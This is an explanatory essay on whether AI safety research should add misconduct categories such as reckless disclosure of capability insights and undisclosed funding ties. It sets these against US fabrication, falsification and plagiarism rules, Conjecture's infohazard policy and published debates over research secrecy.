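# Should AI safety research have its own misconduct categories?

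## What counts as research misconduct today, and whom the rules reach

Research misconduct is behaviour in research that a rule names as punishable and a formal investigation has established. The US federal government recognises three kinds: fabrication, falsification and plagiarism (FFP). AI safety research, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, has developed mostly outside this system, and some of the acts that worry people in the field have nothing to do with faked data. This raises the question of whether the field should have its own misconduct categories, which no AI safety body appears to have created yet.

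Two invented cases show the difficulty. A safety researcher studying how models learn finds a way to make training a large model much cheaper. She knows it could help careless developers build stronger systems sooner, but she posts it anyway, with correct numbers and working code. In the second case, an evaluator publishes a test of a company's new model and hides that the company paid for the test. His method is sound and his scores are correct.

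### Why neither case is FFP

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Federal Policy on Research Misconduct* (2000) defines misconduct for all US agencies as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. Fabrication is "making up data or results and recording or reporting them". Falsification is tampering with a study's materials, equipment or processes, or altering or leaving out data or results, so that the research record no longer represents the research accurately. Plagiarism is "appropriation of another person's ideas, processes, results, or words without giving appropriate credit". Honest error and differences of opinion do not count. The Department of Health and Human Services kept these definitions when it rewrote its own regulation, *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), but excluded reuse of one's own text and authorship disputes from misconduct.

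Posting the trick doesn't meet any part of this definition. The researcher made nothing up, her record is accurate, and the idea is hers. If she had taken the idea from a colleague without credit, she would have committed plagiarism, but crediting the colleague would have avoided the offence, however dangerous the trick was.

An evaluator who hides a company's payment comes closer to misconduct, because leaving something out can be falsification. But the definition covers omitted data or results, and a sponsor's name is neither. In its notes on the policy, the Office of Science and Technology Policy accepted that misrepresenting a researcher's qualifications in a grant application may count as falsification or fabrication, even though a CV is not experimental data. Someone could try to extend that reading to sponsors, though the notes do not go that far. Dropping a bad score to please the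 company would clearly be falsification, whether or not the evaluator disclosed the payment.

### States of mind and proof

FFP is not enough by itself for a finding, the formal decision that a named person committed misconduct. The act must also depart significantly from the accepted practices of the relevant research community, and the person must have acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The 2005 version of the health research rule left those three words undefined. HHS has now defined them, for allegations that institutions receive from 1 January 2026 onwards:

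- To act intentionally is to act "with the aim of carrying out the act".
- To act knowingly is to act "with awareness of the act".
- To act recklessly is to propose, perform, review or report research "with indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification, or plagiarism".

The last of these matters most for AI safety, because people who want to punish dangerous publication naturally call it "reckless". HHS had first proposed a looser wording, acting "without proper caution despite a known risk". *Research Misconduct*, by the law firm Foley & Lardner, compares the two versions. The draft didn't specify the kind of risk, so it could have been read to include a risk of harm. The final text rules out that reading by requiring a known risk of FFP. The researcher who posted the trick is therefore not reckless under this definition, though she may well be in the ordinary sense.

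Mere carelessness is also not misconduct under the federal rules, which require at least recklessness. The National Academies' *Fostering Integrity in Research* (2017), a report from the bodies that advise the US government on science, distinguishes recklessness from negligence using the Model Penal Code, a 1962 template for criminal law. A reckless person consciously disregards a substantial risk, while a negligent person fails to notice one they should have noticed.

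The standard of proof is a preponderance of the evidence, meaning the charge is more likely true than not. Some commenters on the 2000 policy wanted "clear and convincing" evidence instead. The Office of Science and Technology Policy kept the lower standard, arguing that most civil fraud cases use it and that the public has even more at stake than the accused.

### A case from allegation to sanction

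Suppose a colleague accuses a postdoc on a federal health grant of deleting the trial results that spoiled a paper. HHS makes the university responsible for responding first. Its research integrity officer assesses whether the allegation fits the definition of misconduct, whether it involves work supported by the Public Health Service (which includes the National Institutes of Health), and whether it is credible and specific enough to lead to evidence. If the allegation meets all three criteria, the officer secures the notebooks and files and opens an inquiry, a preliminary review by the officer or a committee that normally lasts no more than 90 days. The inquiry cannot find that misconduct occurred, only that the allegation warrants an investigation.

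The university then has 30 days to begin the investigation and 180 days to complete it. The investigators interview the postdoc, the accuser and the witnesses. The postdoc receives the transcripts and has 30 days to comment on a draft report. A senior official, who cannot be the integrity officer, makes the decision. The university has to prove misconduct, though the postdoc has to prove any affirmative defence she raises. The decision must take into account credible evidence of honest error.

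Destroying research records after learning of an allegation counts as evidence of misconduct, and so does claiming to have the records but refusing to hand them over. Simply not having kept records no longer does. The law firm Ropes & Gray expects this change to "plague the research misconduct process", since an accused researcher can deny having any records.

The file then goes to the Office of Research Integrity (ORI), the part of HHS that oversees these cases. ORI may close the case, settle it, make its own finding or send the case back to the university to fix gaps in the record. If ORI makes a finding, the postdoc has 30 days to contest it before an administrative law judge. The judge decides whether the finding and the proposed sanctions are reasonable and free of material error, without hearing the case afresh. The ruling is a recommendation to the Assistant Secretary for Health.

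Sanctions range from a letter of reprimand or a required retraction to supervision of the person's grants and a ban on advising the Public Health Service. HHS can also try to recover the grant money, and a separate procedure can temporarily bar a researcher from federal funding. ORI may publish the finding and, if the person's current employer is covered by the same rule, notify that employer. The university's own finding stands whether or not ORI makes one.

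The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most fields of basic research, gives institutions the same 90 and 180 days but divides the later work differently. Its inspector general investigates and makes recommendations. Under *45 CFR 689* (2021), the deputy director then decides the case and the director hears appeals.

An integrity officer would dismiss complaints about both invented cases at the initial review. Neither the complaint about the posted trick nor the one about the hidden payer would allege fabrication, falsification or plagiarism (FFP).

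### Misconduct, bad practice and other wrongs

An act that falls outside FFP can still be unacceptable. The National Academies sort bad behaviour in research into three tiers. The top tier, research misconduct, should cover only acts that seriously depart from the values of research and involve an intent to mislead. It should also have clear boundaries, so that it excludes wrongs that another system handles better.

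Detrimental research practices rank below misconduct. The 2017 Academies committee's examples include honorary authorship, failure to keep or share the data and code behind a result, neglectful supervision, and statistics that mislead without amounting to falsification. Institutions and journals can engage in these practices as well as individuals. A 1992 Academies report had called many of them "questionable research practices", but the 2017 committee thought that some were simply wrong and that together they might do more damage than misconduct. Even so, its main remedy was better practice, with corrective action only in some cases.

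The remaining tier, other misconduct, covers harassment, misuse of funds, vandalism and gross negligence, which are not specific to research even when they happen in a laboratory. It also covers breaches of government research regulations, such as those on radioactive materials or recombinant DNA.

Concealing a sponsor fits most naturally among the detrimental practices, although the committee's examples do not mention sponsors. Some codes abroad treat it as more serious. A 2013 Research Councils UK list, reproduced by the Academies, classed failure to declare material interests as unacceptable conduct, alongside fabrication and plagiarism.

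Posting the training trick is harder to classify. It misleads nobody, so it is not misconduct under the Academies' test, and it adds a true result to the research record rather than damaging it. The closest case is a biologist's breach of a safety regulation on recombinant DNA, but where no regulation governs the publication of a training method, posting one fits none of the three tiers.

A misconduct category is also only one way to regulate research, and the posted trick would be treated differently under others. Under a professional standard, such as a code that calls for consulting colleagues before releasing risky results, the researcher has fallen short of good practice. Her peers may tell her so, but nobody has to investigate. Such codes can still matter in a formal misconduct case, because a finding requires a departure from "accepted practices", and HHS counts commonly accepted professional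 codes among them.

A company that forbids unapproved posts can dismiss her for this one, however harmless the trick, and need not tell anyone outside why. But it can't discipline people who never worked there. The law covers more people and can impose heavier penalties, but it needs a statute or an enforceable contract, and a court. The federal misconduct rules don't replace employers' rules or the law, and ORI passes suspected fraud to the Justice Department or other investigators. A misconduct category adds a judgement against a named person, made by the research community or its funders, that can follow her to her next job.

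### Who does AI safety research, and which of them the rules reach

Companies, universities, nonprofits and governments all do AI safety research. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket* lists Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford as the biggest producers of AI safety articles. Other AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, also have safety teams. Nonprofits such as METR, which tests what AI models can do unaided, rely largely on donations. The UK government, for example, runs the AI Security Institute.

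The US federal policy on research misconduct, written by the Office of Science and Technology Policy, covers all fields of science, engineering and mathematics, including AI. It applies to universities, industrial laboratories and independent researchers, but only when they use federal research funds. The policy creates no duties until an agency puts it into effect. The Office of Research Integrity's *Federal Policies* page lists the Defense Department, NASA and NSF among the agencies that have done so.

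For AI safety this produces a patchwork:

| Who does the work | Who pays | Do federal misconduct rules apply? |
|---|---|---|
| University team | NSF grant | Yes |
| The same team | Private donor | No, only the university's own policy |
| AI company | Its own revenue | No |
| Nonprofit evaluator | Donations or client fees | No |
| US government laboratory | Federal budget | Yes, once its agency has put the policy into effect |
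| UK government institute | UK budget | No |

According to the NSF Office of Inspector General (2024), misconduct must relate to an NSF proposal or award to fall under NSF's rule, even at an institution that receives NSF funds. Federal rules can therefore cover one of a professor's papers and not the next. The HHS rule covers even less AI safety research, because HHS limits it to biomedical and behavioural research. It might cover a study of how chatbots affect depressed patients if a health grant funded the work, but it would not cover a paper on detecting deception inside a language model.

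A company scientist who invented safety test results in company-funded research would clearly have committed fabrication but would face no federal misconduct case. The employer could still dismiss the scientist, and a journal could retract the paper. For much of AI safety, then, whom the federal rules cover is a bigger problem than how they define misconduct, and adding categories to the definition would not extend that coverage.

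The 2000 policy expressly leaves research institutions "or other entities" free to adopt additional misconduct policies. In one count cited by the National Academies, more than half of 189 universities had definitions of misconduct broader than the federal one. An AI safety funder, conference or professional society could also adopt a broader definition.

### Capability insights, infohazards and the four positions

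Any such rule would need terms for what it forbids. A capability insight is an idea, method or result that would help others build more capable AI. A training trick is one example. Safety work can produce capability insights by accident, because understanding why a model fails often helps researchers improve it. An infohazard is true information whose spread can cause harm. Some AI safety writers call it an "exfohazard" when it harms people other than the person who learns it.

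The two ideas overlap but are not the same. A recipe for a pathogen is an infohazard unrelated to AI capabilities. A capability insight is an infohazard only if more capable AI, or getting it sooner, does harm, and researchers disagree about whether it does, both in general and for particular results. The evaluator's case depends on a different term, the undisclosed tie, which is a funding, employment, ownership or access arrangement that bears on a piece of research and that someone keeps from its readers or contributors. The dispute over FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that OpenAI funded, concerned such a tie.

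There are four main positions on what to do about such acts. One is to create new misconduct categories, especially for undisclosed ties and for reckless disclosure (sharing a capability insight while disregarding a known risk of serious harm). Another is to limit misconduct to fabrication, falsification and plagiarism, so that a finding still means that someone corrupted the research record or stole another person's work. A middle course is to write the duties into professional standards and rely on training, peer pressure and disclosure forms rather than misconduct findings. The fourth is to leave leaks to employers and the courts, which can already use contracts, dismissal and trade secret law.

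## The case for new misconduct categories in AI safety research

A researcher who posts a cheaper way to train large models knowingly puts other people's safety at risk, yet no integrity officer could open a case against her. That gap is the main reason to want new misconduct categories. Nobody appears to have published a full argument for closing it with a misconduct rule, but safety researchers make most of that argument when they explain why they keep some work secret.

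### The argument from harmful truths

Put as strongly as possible, the argument has five steps:

1. Fabrication, falsification and plagiarism are offences because they damage the truth of the research record.
2. Safety research can also do harm through true statements.
3. That harm may be irreversible, and it may fall on people outside the field.
4. The field's present sanction, a bad reputation among colleagues, works only on insiders.
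5. The field should therefore name the breach in advance and make it punishable.

The claim about the research record is almost right, but plagiarism is an exception. Fabrication and falsification put false things into the record, whereas a plagiarized paragraph can be entirely true and still wrong the person who wrote it first. The federal definition therefore already covers one wrong that has little to do with truth, which helps the case for adding another. Still, plagiarists cheat a colleague and fabricators cheat readers, while a researcher who posts a working trick of her own cheats nobody. Her offence, if it is one, is exposing outsiders to harm, as a factory owner does by polluting.

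It is hard to deny that true statements can do harm, but it is less clear whether safety research produces harmful ones often enough to need a rule. Conjecture, an AI safety company that Connor Leahy co-founded in London in 2022, was certain that some of its staff would stumble on ways to make AI more capable while studying alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. One example raised in this debate is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model towards the ones they prefer. On one account, this was safety research that let OpenAI turn an odd text predictor into a generally useful product. Not everyone in the field accepts the example, and it shows harm only if commercial developers wouldn't soon have found the method anyway.

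This step also depends on the disputed view that getting more capable AI sooner is bad. Conjecture held this view, and the infohazards it cared about were those that bring forward artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can. A researcher who thinks faster progress is good on balance can accept the rest of the argument and still think there is nothing to punish.

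The best argument for new categories is that some disclosures can't be undone. A journal can retract a fabricated result, and readers who hear of the retraction stop relying on it. Retracting a training trick that works is useless, because developers who have read it will go on using it and a public attempt to withdraw it would advertise it. Withholding a result is easier to reverse, since the researcher can publish it a year later, although safety colleagues go without it in the meantime. But an irreversible disclosure does little harm if the trick saves only 2% of the cost of training, or if three other groups would have found it within a month. Conjecture conceded that some infohazards are far worse to disclose than others and that people usually can't tell beforehand which ones. That is a good reason for caution, but it would also make it hard for an investigator to prove that a particular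 researcher knew of a particular risk.

Research misconduct in other fields can also harm outsiders, as when invented data from a drug trial kills patients. AI safety research differs in who has a reason to complain. Scientists who waste months on a false result have their own reasons to expose the person who made it up, but a training trick that works helps the researchers who read about it. The people it might eventually hurt don't know it exists, so someone with a duty to object will have to do so for them, which is an argument for an institution of some kind.

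Conjecture admitted that trust between safety organisations rested mostly on the threat that "if you leak agreed-upon secrets your reputation is forever tarnished". It thought this was enough for a small field in 2022. The threat means less to a researcher who is about to join a company that pays people to make models more capable. Enforcing trust through gossip is also unfair to the accused, who may never see the evidence and has nobody to appeal to. A formal process could fix that unfairness, but a researcher who doesn't need grants or conference places from the safety field could ignore a formal finding as easily as gossip.

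Naming a breach in advance is better than punishing people under an unwritten rule. It may also help researchers cooperate. Conjecture argued that two organisations can talk more freely when both know what they may pass on, and to whom. But organisations can get these benefits from a contract or a professional standard. To conclude that the breach should be called misconduct, a supporter must also show that the act is serious enough and clear enough to justify a judgement that follows a person from job to job, and none of the five steps establishes this.

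### Four candidate categories

Only one of the plausible new categories, reckless disclosure, rests on the argument from harmful truths. The other three need arguments of their own.

- **Reckless disclosure:** sharing a capability insight despite a known risk of serious harm.
- **Undisclosed ties:** hiding a funder or a similar connection that bears on the research.
- **Suppression of adverse safety results:** withholding evidence that an AI system is more dangerous than the people relying on it believe, or pressing someone else to withhold it.
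- **Sabotage of others' research:** deliberately damaging or obstructing another researcher's experiments, data, code or models.

The argument about undisclosed ties concerns trust. Readers who don't know that a company paid for a test can't decide how much to discount the result, and contributors who don't know may give help they would otherwise have refused.

Suppression and sabotage partly overlap with falsification. Dropping the worst scores from a paper is falsification, but shelving the whole study is not, because there is no published record to misrepresent. A suppression category would cover shelved studies. Someone who corrupts a rival's data so that the results come out wrong may have committed falsification, since the federal definition includes tampering with materials and processes. Wiping the rival's trained models so that the study never finishes is closer to vandalism, which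 the National Academies would leave to other systems.

Avoiding reckless disclosure can conflict with avoiding suppression. Suppose an evaluator discovers that a company's model looks harmless on hacking tests only because the company used it clumsily, and that a page of supporting code makes it competent at hacking. Publishing the code would show everyone how to make a model better at hacking, but saying nothing would withhold an adverse safety result. She could report the finding without the code, but readers would then have to take the result on trust, and some would look for the method once they knew it existed.

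Rules against both reckless disclosure and suppression would have to tell a researcher who finds a flaw what to do. They could protect researchers who report privately to both the developer and an outside body, which would satisfy both duties. Without such a provision, a company could accuse its critics of reckless disclosure whenever they exposed a flaw, and the critics could accuse the company of suppression whenever it kept a method quiet, perhaps sincerely in both cases.

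### Conjecture's infohazard policy

The nearest thing to a working rule against reckless disclosure comes from inside one company. Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022) bound employees, interns and collaborators. It covered only direct infohazards about AGI capabilities, so a merely embarrassing fact did not count, and it did not apply to anything people had said before it came into force. Conjecture listed five things that staff should presume to be infohazards if they leaked:

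- code that trains neural networks faster;
- a new technique that trains them faster;
- a new and specific theory that leads to such techniques;
- the fact that Conjecture has used, built or deployed an already published technique for faster training;
- the fact that Conjecture is interested in doing so.

Conjecture treated even a published technique as a secret because it reasoned that news that it was using the technique, or was interested in it, would draw more attention to a harmful idea. The researcher in the invented case would have breached the list twice, with her method and with her code.

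Conjecture's staff had to sort code repositories, projects and, where necessary, single ideas into three levels. Only named people on a written list could know a *secret*. *Private* information could go to looser groups, such as the staff of another safety organisation, but not into a paper or onto a forum. *Public* information could go to anyone, though Conjecture still asked for discretion. An access document for each secret or private project recorded who knew about it and which details they could discuss more widely. People were to share secrets by word of mouth where they could and, if an outsider asked directly, to admit that a secrecy policy existed and explain why.

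Under Conjecture's policy, Leahy, then the chief executive, was the "infohazard coordinator" and had access to everything. Anyone could ask him to make a new project secret, and he had to justify a refusal. In general, anything that could conceivably advance capabilities was to start as secret. To move a project from secret to private, all its members and the coordinator had to agree. To make it public, all its members had to agree and a strong majority of trusted outsiders had to approve. When Conjecture posted the policy on a forum, it was still looking for those outsiders, and it named the alignment researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth as examples of people it was considering.

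The policy allowed some risk. In one of the example scenarios Conjecture kept with it, an employee has an idea for an experiment with a very small chance of boosting capabilities. Conjecture advised that if the idea also helps alignment, the employee can discuss it without treating it as secret, since "a policy should be practical". In another scenario, an employee at a social gathering hears a stranger describe an idea close to a secret project and may never get another chance to talk to them. Conjecture advised the employee to listen and say nothing about the project.

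### The arithmetic of leaks

Conjecture defended this compartmentalising with a short calculation. If each of 30 people keeps every secret with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that nobody leaks is *p*³⁰. With *p* at 99%, 95% and 90%, that comes to 74%, 21% and 4%. Conjecture gave these figures without stating the independence assumption, on which they depend heavily. The table also gives the results for a group of five, and the range of possible results for 30 people if their behaviour is linked in some unknown way.

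| Chance that each person keeps every secret | Chance that all 30 do, if independent | Chance that all of a group of 5 do, if independent | Possible range for 30, without independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 74% | 95% | 70% to 99% |
| 95% | 21% | 77% | 0% to 95% |
| 90% | 4% | 59% | 0% to 90% |

People's chances of leaking are probably not independent. Conjecture thought that people were more likely to leak when their main project was secret, long-running or frightening, or when their trusted friends were outside the group that knew. Members of one team tend to share those conditions, so if one is close to leaking, others may be too. Leaks would then come in clusters, and the chance of no leak at all would be higher than the figure that assumes independence. Conjecture concluded that secrets shared with the whole company "will leak out". That fits the two lower rows, but at 99% reliability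 the company would more likely than not have kept its secrets.

The calculation offers some support for sanctions. Raising each person's reliability from 95% to 99% lifts a group of 30's chance of keeping the secret from 21% to 74%, so a penalty that made people slightly more careful could matter a lot. But telling only five people, each still 95% reliable, lifts it to 77%. The threat of dismissal also works mainly on deliberate leakers, whereas Conjecture expected some information to get out by mistake.

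### Judging a leak

Conjecture called leaking a major breach of trust towards the whole alignment community. Its policy made immediate dismissal the penalty for intentional violations, even by senior leaders, and it asked staff to sign nondisclosure agreements that repeated the policy. An employee who instead let something slip by mistake in conversation was to tell the project lead and the coordinator at once, before going back to the people who had heard it. Conjecture promised to be particularly lenient in the early months, and said it would not dismiss anyone for raising a concern in good faith unless the leak was especially egregious.

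Leahy, the coordinator, could decide alone whether a leak was intentional, but everyone who knew the secret was entitled to see how he had reached the decision. Conjecture noted that his reputation was at stake. If Leahy himself was suspected, his co-founder Gabriel Alfour would judge the case, possibly with outside reviewers.

Conjecture's rule against leaking secrets had several parts of a misconduct rule, including a list of forbidden acts, a test of the person's state of mind, a judge and a penalty. But it set no standard of proof and provided no appeal. Under the federal health rules, the official who decides a case cannot be the integrity officer who handled it. At Conjecture, Leahy knew every secret, helped to classify it and then judged the people accused of leaking it. Conjecture also did not promise to publish its verdicts, so a dismissed leaker's next employer might never learn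 the reason for the dismissal.

The policy also had no category for recklessness. Conjecture distinguished intentional leaks from mistakes, but an employee who knows a conversation is risky and continues anyway falls somewhere between the two. A reckless disclosure category would be meant to cover such cases.

Conjecture's coordinator rarely had to decide, after a leak, how dangerous the information was, because he and the project lead had settled that when they chose the disclosure level. He usually had to determine only whether the employee had told someone who was not on the list. A company can label its own projects this way, but nobody labels the ideas of independent researchers, so a rule for the whole field would require someone to judge the danger in every case.

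Some readers of the policy Conjecture posted worried about how it would work in practice. One disliked the need for consensus and predicted that waiting for outside reviewers would make the process take months instead of days. The same reader thought that a chief executive who alone knew every secret would have nobody to discuss strategy with, and suggested that two people should know everything. Another pointed out that, perversely, the more people knew a secret, the more of them had to agree before anyone could relax the restrictions on it.

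Outside critics of Conjecture made a more serious complaint in 2023. They argued that staff who couldn't see most of the company's projects might not be able to tell whether it was adding to the risk from AI. They also found its new research plan hard to assess, because Conjecture was withholding details under the policy. The conflict between reckless disclosure and suppression arises here within a single organisation, because limiting who can see a project can keep bad news from getting out as well as dangerous methods.

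Few others followed Conjecture's example. In a November 2022 review of its first eight months, Conjecture (2022) reported that the policy bound all its employees and that many people and organisations had praised it. No other organisation had publicly committed to anything similar, and Conjecture knew of only one that had done so privately. Anthropic has since described a formal review procedure for difficult publication decisions, but it governs what the company releases and is not a misconduct rule for researchers.

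Conjecture had planned to review its policy every quarter and to write better guidelines for choosing disclosure levels after a few months' trial. No revised version or dismissal under the policy appears to be public. In March 2026 Leahy announced that the Conjecture project was ending and that he was joining ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI. Former staff may still owe duties under their nondisclosure agreements, depending on the terms, but it is unclear who, if anyone, now does the coordinator's job of classifying secrets and judging leaks. The public record therefore doesn't show whether the policy prevented any leaks.

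### Calls for restraint

Other alignment researchers have asked the whole field to keep more secrets. They have not proposed investigations, findings or penalties, so it would be wrong to count them as supporters of a misconduct category.

Tamsin Leake has made the most sweeping appeal, asking people to stop publishing ideas, insights and research about AI and to share them only in private conversations between trusted alignment researchers. Leake argues that researchers need to learn to align a superintelligent AI before someone builds one, so work should be published only if it helps alignment more than it helps capabilities. Leake thinks almost nothing meets that test, because far more people work on capabilities, with far more money, and they can use most of what alignment researchers discover. Leake adds that alignment takes longer, because more of the work has to happen in sequence.

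Leake rejected the usual excuses for sharing dangerous ideas. Leake argued that researchers shouldn't spread an idea further just because it is already public, since if a ship has 85% sailed, there is no need to make it 87%. Leake also argued that a small contribution in the wrong direction is still in the wrong direction, and that labelling an idea as dangerous only tells people that it is powerful. When asked where researchers should share their work privately, Leake admitted that no infrastructure for this existed and suggested that they keep it to themselves or find something other than AI to think about.

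In the discussion that followed, Leake took a milder position, explaining that the aim was to make people weigh the decision to publish, since some were not doing so and others overestimated the benefits. Leake also thought it was generally good to publish research on what goals an AI should have, as opposed to how to instil them.

Many of the replies were critical. One commenter argued that people can't do their best thinking "under the conditions of paranoid secrecy", and asked where the forbidden zone ended and whether researchers who build music generators, those who model primate vision, or Alan Turing had done wrong. Another said that ideas are easy to come by and that capabilities researchers ignore most of what they read. In this commenter's view, they lack evidence about which ideas work, and getting it usually takes deliberate experiments. A third thought that alignment work had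 produced very few useful capability insights, if any, and asked for examples, or at least for a trusted third party who could confirm that examples existed.

The strongest objection came from a commenter who estimated that more than ten times as many people work on capabilities as on safety. If the two groups are equally able, moving every safety researcher to capabilities work would speed it up by less than 10%. Suppose that safety publications now speed up capabilities work by 10%, which is surely too high, and that withholding them would remove the whole effect. The world would gain about 10% more time before dangerous AI arrived. If withholding them also halved the speed of safety research, as the commenter supposed for illustration, the field would complete only about 55% as much safety work before then as it otherwise would (1.1 × 0.5).

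The argument's weak point is its assumption that a safety researcher advances capabilities no more than an ordinary capabilities researcher does. A defender of Leake's position replied by citing human feedback, where a single piece of safety research may have had great commercial value. Nobody in the exchange had data on how often that happens, and the 50% figure was also a guess. If safety researchers rarely read one another's work, they would lose much less by staying silent.

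Another alignment researcher has proposed a more modest norm, that researchers should not pass on information if the person who told them considers it dangerous, even if they disagree. Researchers differ widely about how AI might go wrong, and nobody knows who is right. The proposer argues that if everyone feels free to repeat whatever they consider harmless, either someone will eventually repeat something dangerous or people will stop confiding in anyone who disagrees with them. The norm exempts anything people already knew or later work out for themselves, so that cranks can't silence the field by calling ordinary topics dangerous.

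One commenter took the proposal's original wording to mean that if Alice explains her research and Bob, who has nothing to do with it, thinks it dangerous, nobody may repeat what Alice said. Anyone who was worried could then stop others from sharing research. In the clarified version, only the teller's judgement counts, and the listener must keep the information secret until they would have learned it anyway. If that would have taken a week, they must keep it secret for a week. The commenter was content with this but thought it added little to the ordinary rule against repeating what people tell you in confidence. The proposer also acknowledged that the rule would be hard to follow in practice, because the secret may lead a listener towards the same idea while they honestly believe they discovered it independently.

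The duty to keep confidences would be the easier of these appeals for a safety organisation to turn into an enforceable rule. An investigator could ask who told whom, when, and on what understanding, without settling how dangerous the information was. But such a rule would not cover the researcher who posts the training trick, because she found it herself.

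## The case for keeping the definition narrow

If misconduct means only fabrication, falsification and plagiarism (FFP), the researcher who posts the training trick would not be found guilty of it. Some arguments for accepting that result come from an older dispute about science in general. In the late 1980s, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Public Health Service each added an open-ended clause to the three named offences. NSF's clause covered any "other serious deviation from accepted practices". Many scientists wanted the clause removed, and the common federal definition of 2000 dropped it.

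### Schachman's argument

In *What Is Misconduct in Science?* (*Science*, 1993), Howard Schachman, a biologist at the University of California, Berkeley, thought federal agencies had mixed up two jobs. One is to give researchers advice on sharing data, assigning authorship and treating colleagues, which can range widely. The other is to decide whom the government should cut off from federal research money. Because that penalty can end a career, he wanted the offence to have a "precise, rigorous, and unambiguous definition".

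He borrowed a phrase from C. K. Gunsalus, a specialist in research integrity, and asked officials to distinguish the crooks from the jerks. Many scientists, he wrote, are selfish, arrogant and aggressive without being crooks. Crooks call for government oversight, due process, strong penalties and a published verdict, while incompetence, poor laboratory procedures and bad authorship practices call for education and open discussion within universities.

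Schachman's legal objection was that people have a right to fair notice of which acts can bring punishment. He thought this right was incompatible with the view, which he quoted from a 1992 article in *Science*, that a definition must cover "situations that you can't even now conceive of".

He also feared that a broad definition could threaten unorthodox research. Pioneering work often departs from what most scientists accept, so an official who disliked it could call it a serious deviation. He pointed out that some twentieth-century governments had made publishing such work a major offence and had virtually destroyed whole areas of science. He did not name them, but the Soviet suppression of genetics fits the description.

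Schachman wanted other authorities to punish wrongs that fell outside the definition. He argued that vandalism laws and universities' own rules already cover sabotage, and that NSF could not sanction a saboteur who held no NSF grant. He was angrier that NSF's inspector general had classed a researcher's sexual assaults on students as research misconduct. He thought the university should have dismissed the man and someone should have filed charges. In a footnote, he wondered whether a scientist who used grant money to employ an illegal immigrant would be guilty of scientific misconduct too.

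Leaving misconduct to other authorities works only if one of them can act. A university can dismiss a researcher who assaults someone, and the police can arrest him. But an independent AI researcher who recklessly posts her own training technique has no employer to dismiss her and has probably broken no law. Schachman's argument about sabotage is therefore a good reason for AI safety to leave sabotage to other authorities, but it applies much less well to reckless disclosure.

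He had support on the main point from a 22-member panel of the National Academies, which had unanimously rejected the clause in 1992 (Grinnell, 1995, *COSEPUP on Responsible Science*).

### The National Science Foundation's reply

Schachman was answering Donald Buzzelli, an official in NSF's inspector general's office who had defended the wider definition in *Science* earlier in 1993. By Schachman's account, Buzzelli relied on cases that FFP seemed to miss: researchers who tamper with others' experiments, applicants who misstate their qualifications, and reviewers who use confidential grant proposals for their own purposes. According to the encyclopedia entry *Misconduct in Science*, Buzzelli later stressed in *Serious deviation from accepted practices* (1999) that the clause left the scientific community to set its own ethical standards.

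Buzzelli's office, the NSF Office of Inspector General, responded to Schachman's points without naming him in its *Semiannual Report to the Congress Number 9* (1993). It argued that narrow definitions look precise but are not. Schachman had redefined plagiarism as "misappropriation of intellectual property" to cover reviewers who steal ideas, and the office thought this phrase as vague as the clause it was meant to replace. He had applied it to a dispute over whether scientists had misappropriated a virus and to a graduate student accused of withholding data from her collaborators, though neither is plagiarism in the usual sense. Yet the phrase would not cover a reviewer who reveals other reviewers' names or scores, because those are nobody's intellectual property.

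The office was right that the boundaries of fabrication, falsification and plagiarism (FFP) are unclear. A federal commission on research integrity concluded in 1995 that FFP "is neither narrow nor precise". Even the Academies panel that rejected the clause conceded, in a sentence Grinnell highlighted, that the line between fabrication and creative insight may not be obvious when scientists use data selectively.

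The NSF Office of Inspector General answered the objection about fair notice in its *Semiannual Report to the Congress Number 13* (1995). American courts can strike down a rule as "void for vagueness" if people cannot tell what it forbids, but they have repeatedly upheld broad standards for particular professions because people in a profession know its customs. The Supreme Court, for example, let the government dismiss civil servants "for such cause as will promote the efficiency of the service". The office expected a court to uphold the clause for the same reason.

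It also said that "deviation" meant an ethical lapse, not an unusual method, and that NSF had never made a finding against anyone for using a novel method. A guide for scientists from the National Academies Press reports a stronger claim by federal officials, that nobody had even been accused for using one. This record is evidence against Schachman's fear of persecution. It is weaker evidence about whether scientists become too cautious, because no case is recorded when a scientist drops an unusual method for fear of an accusation.

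Naming offences does not spare investigators from using judgement, even for plagiarism, one of the three supposedly clear offences. The NSF Office of Inspector General described a scientist who had repeatedly copied two other researchers' account of a method without credit. English was not her first language, and she was afraid of distorting the method if she rewrote it. Her university's committee cleared her because she had "no intent to deceive". The office thought she had plainly meant readers to take the words as hers, and that the committee should have asked whether the copying was serious enough to count.

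NSF's defence depends on a community having shared standards. The office's comparison of the clause to a "common law" of science was plausible for something like the secrecy of peer review, but AI safety researchers have no such agreement about capability insights. Some ask colleagues to publish almost nothing, while others doubt that safety work has ever helped capabilities much. A panel applying "accepted practices" to the posted trick would find no settled practice and would probably fall back on its members' own views of how dangerous AI is. The defence works better when an evaluator hides a company's payment, since researchers in many fields already expect authors to say who paid.

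### Experience with infohazard norms

A different objection comes from inside the field. In 2023 an alignment researcher who had once favoured infohazard norms, the informal expectation that people keep dangerous ideas to themselves, said experience had changed their mind. They argued that people use the norms far too often, with predictably bad results. The researcher still thought that anyone who finds a way to train models 100 times faster should generally not share it.

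Poor feedback causes most of the problems with keeping research ideas secret. A researcher who keeps an idea secret never hears from the outsider who knows that it is old or wrong. Most clever ideas in machine learning fail when someone tries them at scale, but a safety researcher may be unwilling to run the test, since testing a dangerous idea is itself capabilities work. Checking the literature also seems pointless for an idea nobody will pursue. One critic of this secrecy had several times been told a supposedly dangerous idea and recognised it as one that had been published years earlier and had produced mixed results.

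Status makes the problem worse, because someone who claims to have an infohazard looks both brilliant and responsible, and nobody can show otherwise without seeing the idea. The critic compared this to a market in which nobody can bet against a stock, so its price stays too high. Access to secrets also becomes a mark of rank inside organisations.

People can also use secrecy to exert power over others. A leader can defend a decision by saying the reasons are too dangerous to share, or keep staff from comparing notes and noticing a pattern of bad behaviour. Threatening to fire people for leaking can silence whistleblowers. The critic presented most of the other failures as honest mistakes but treated these as possible abuses.

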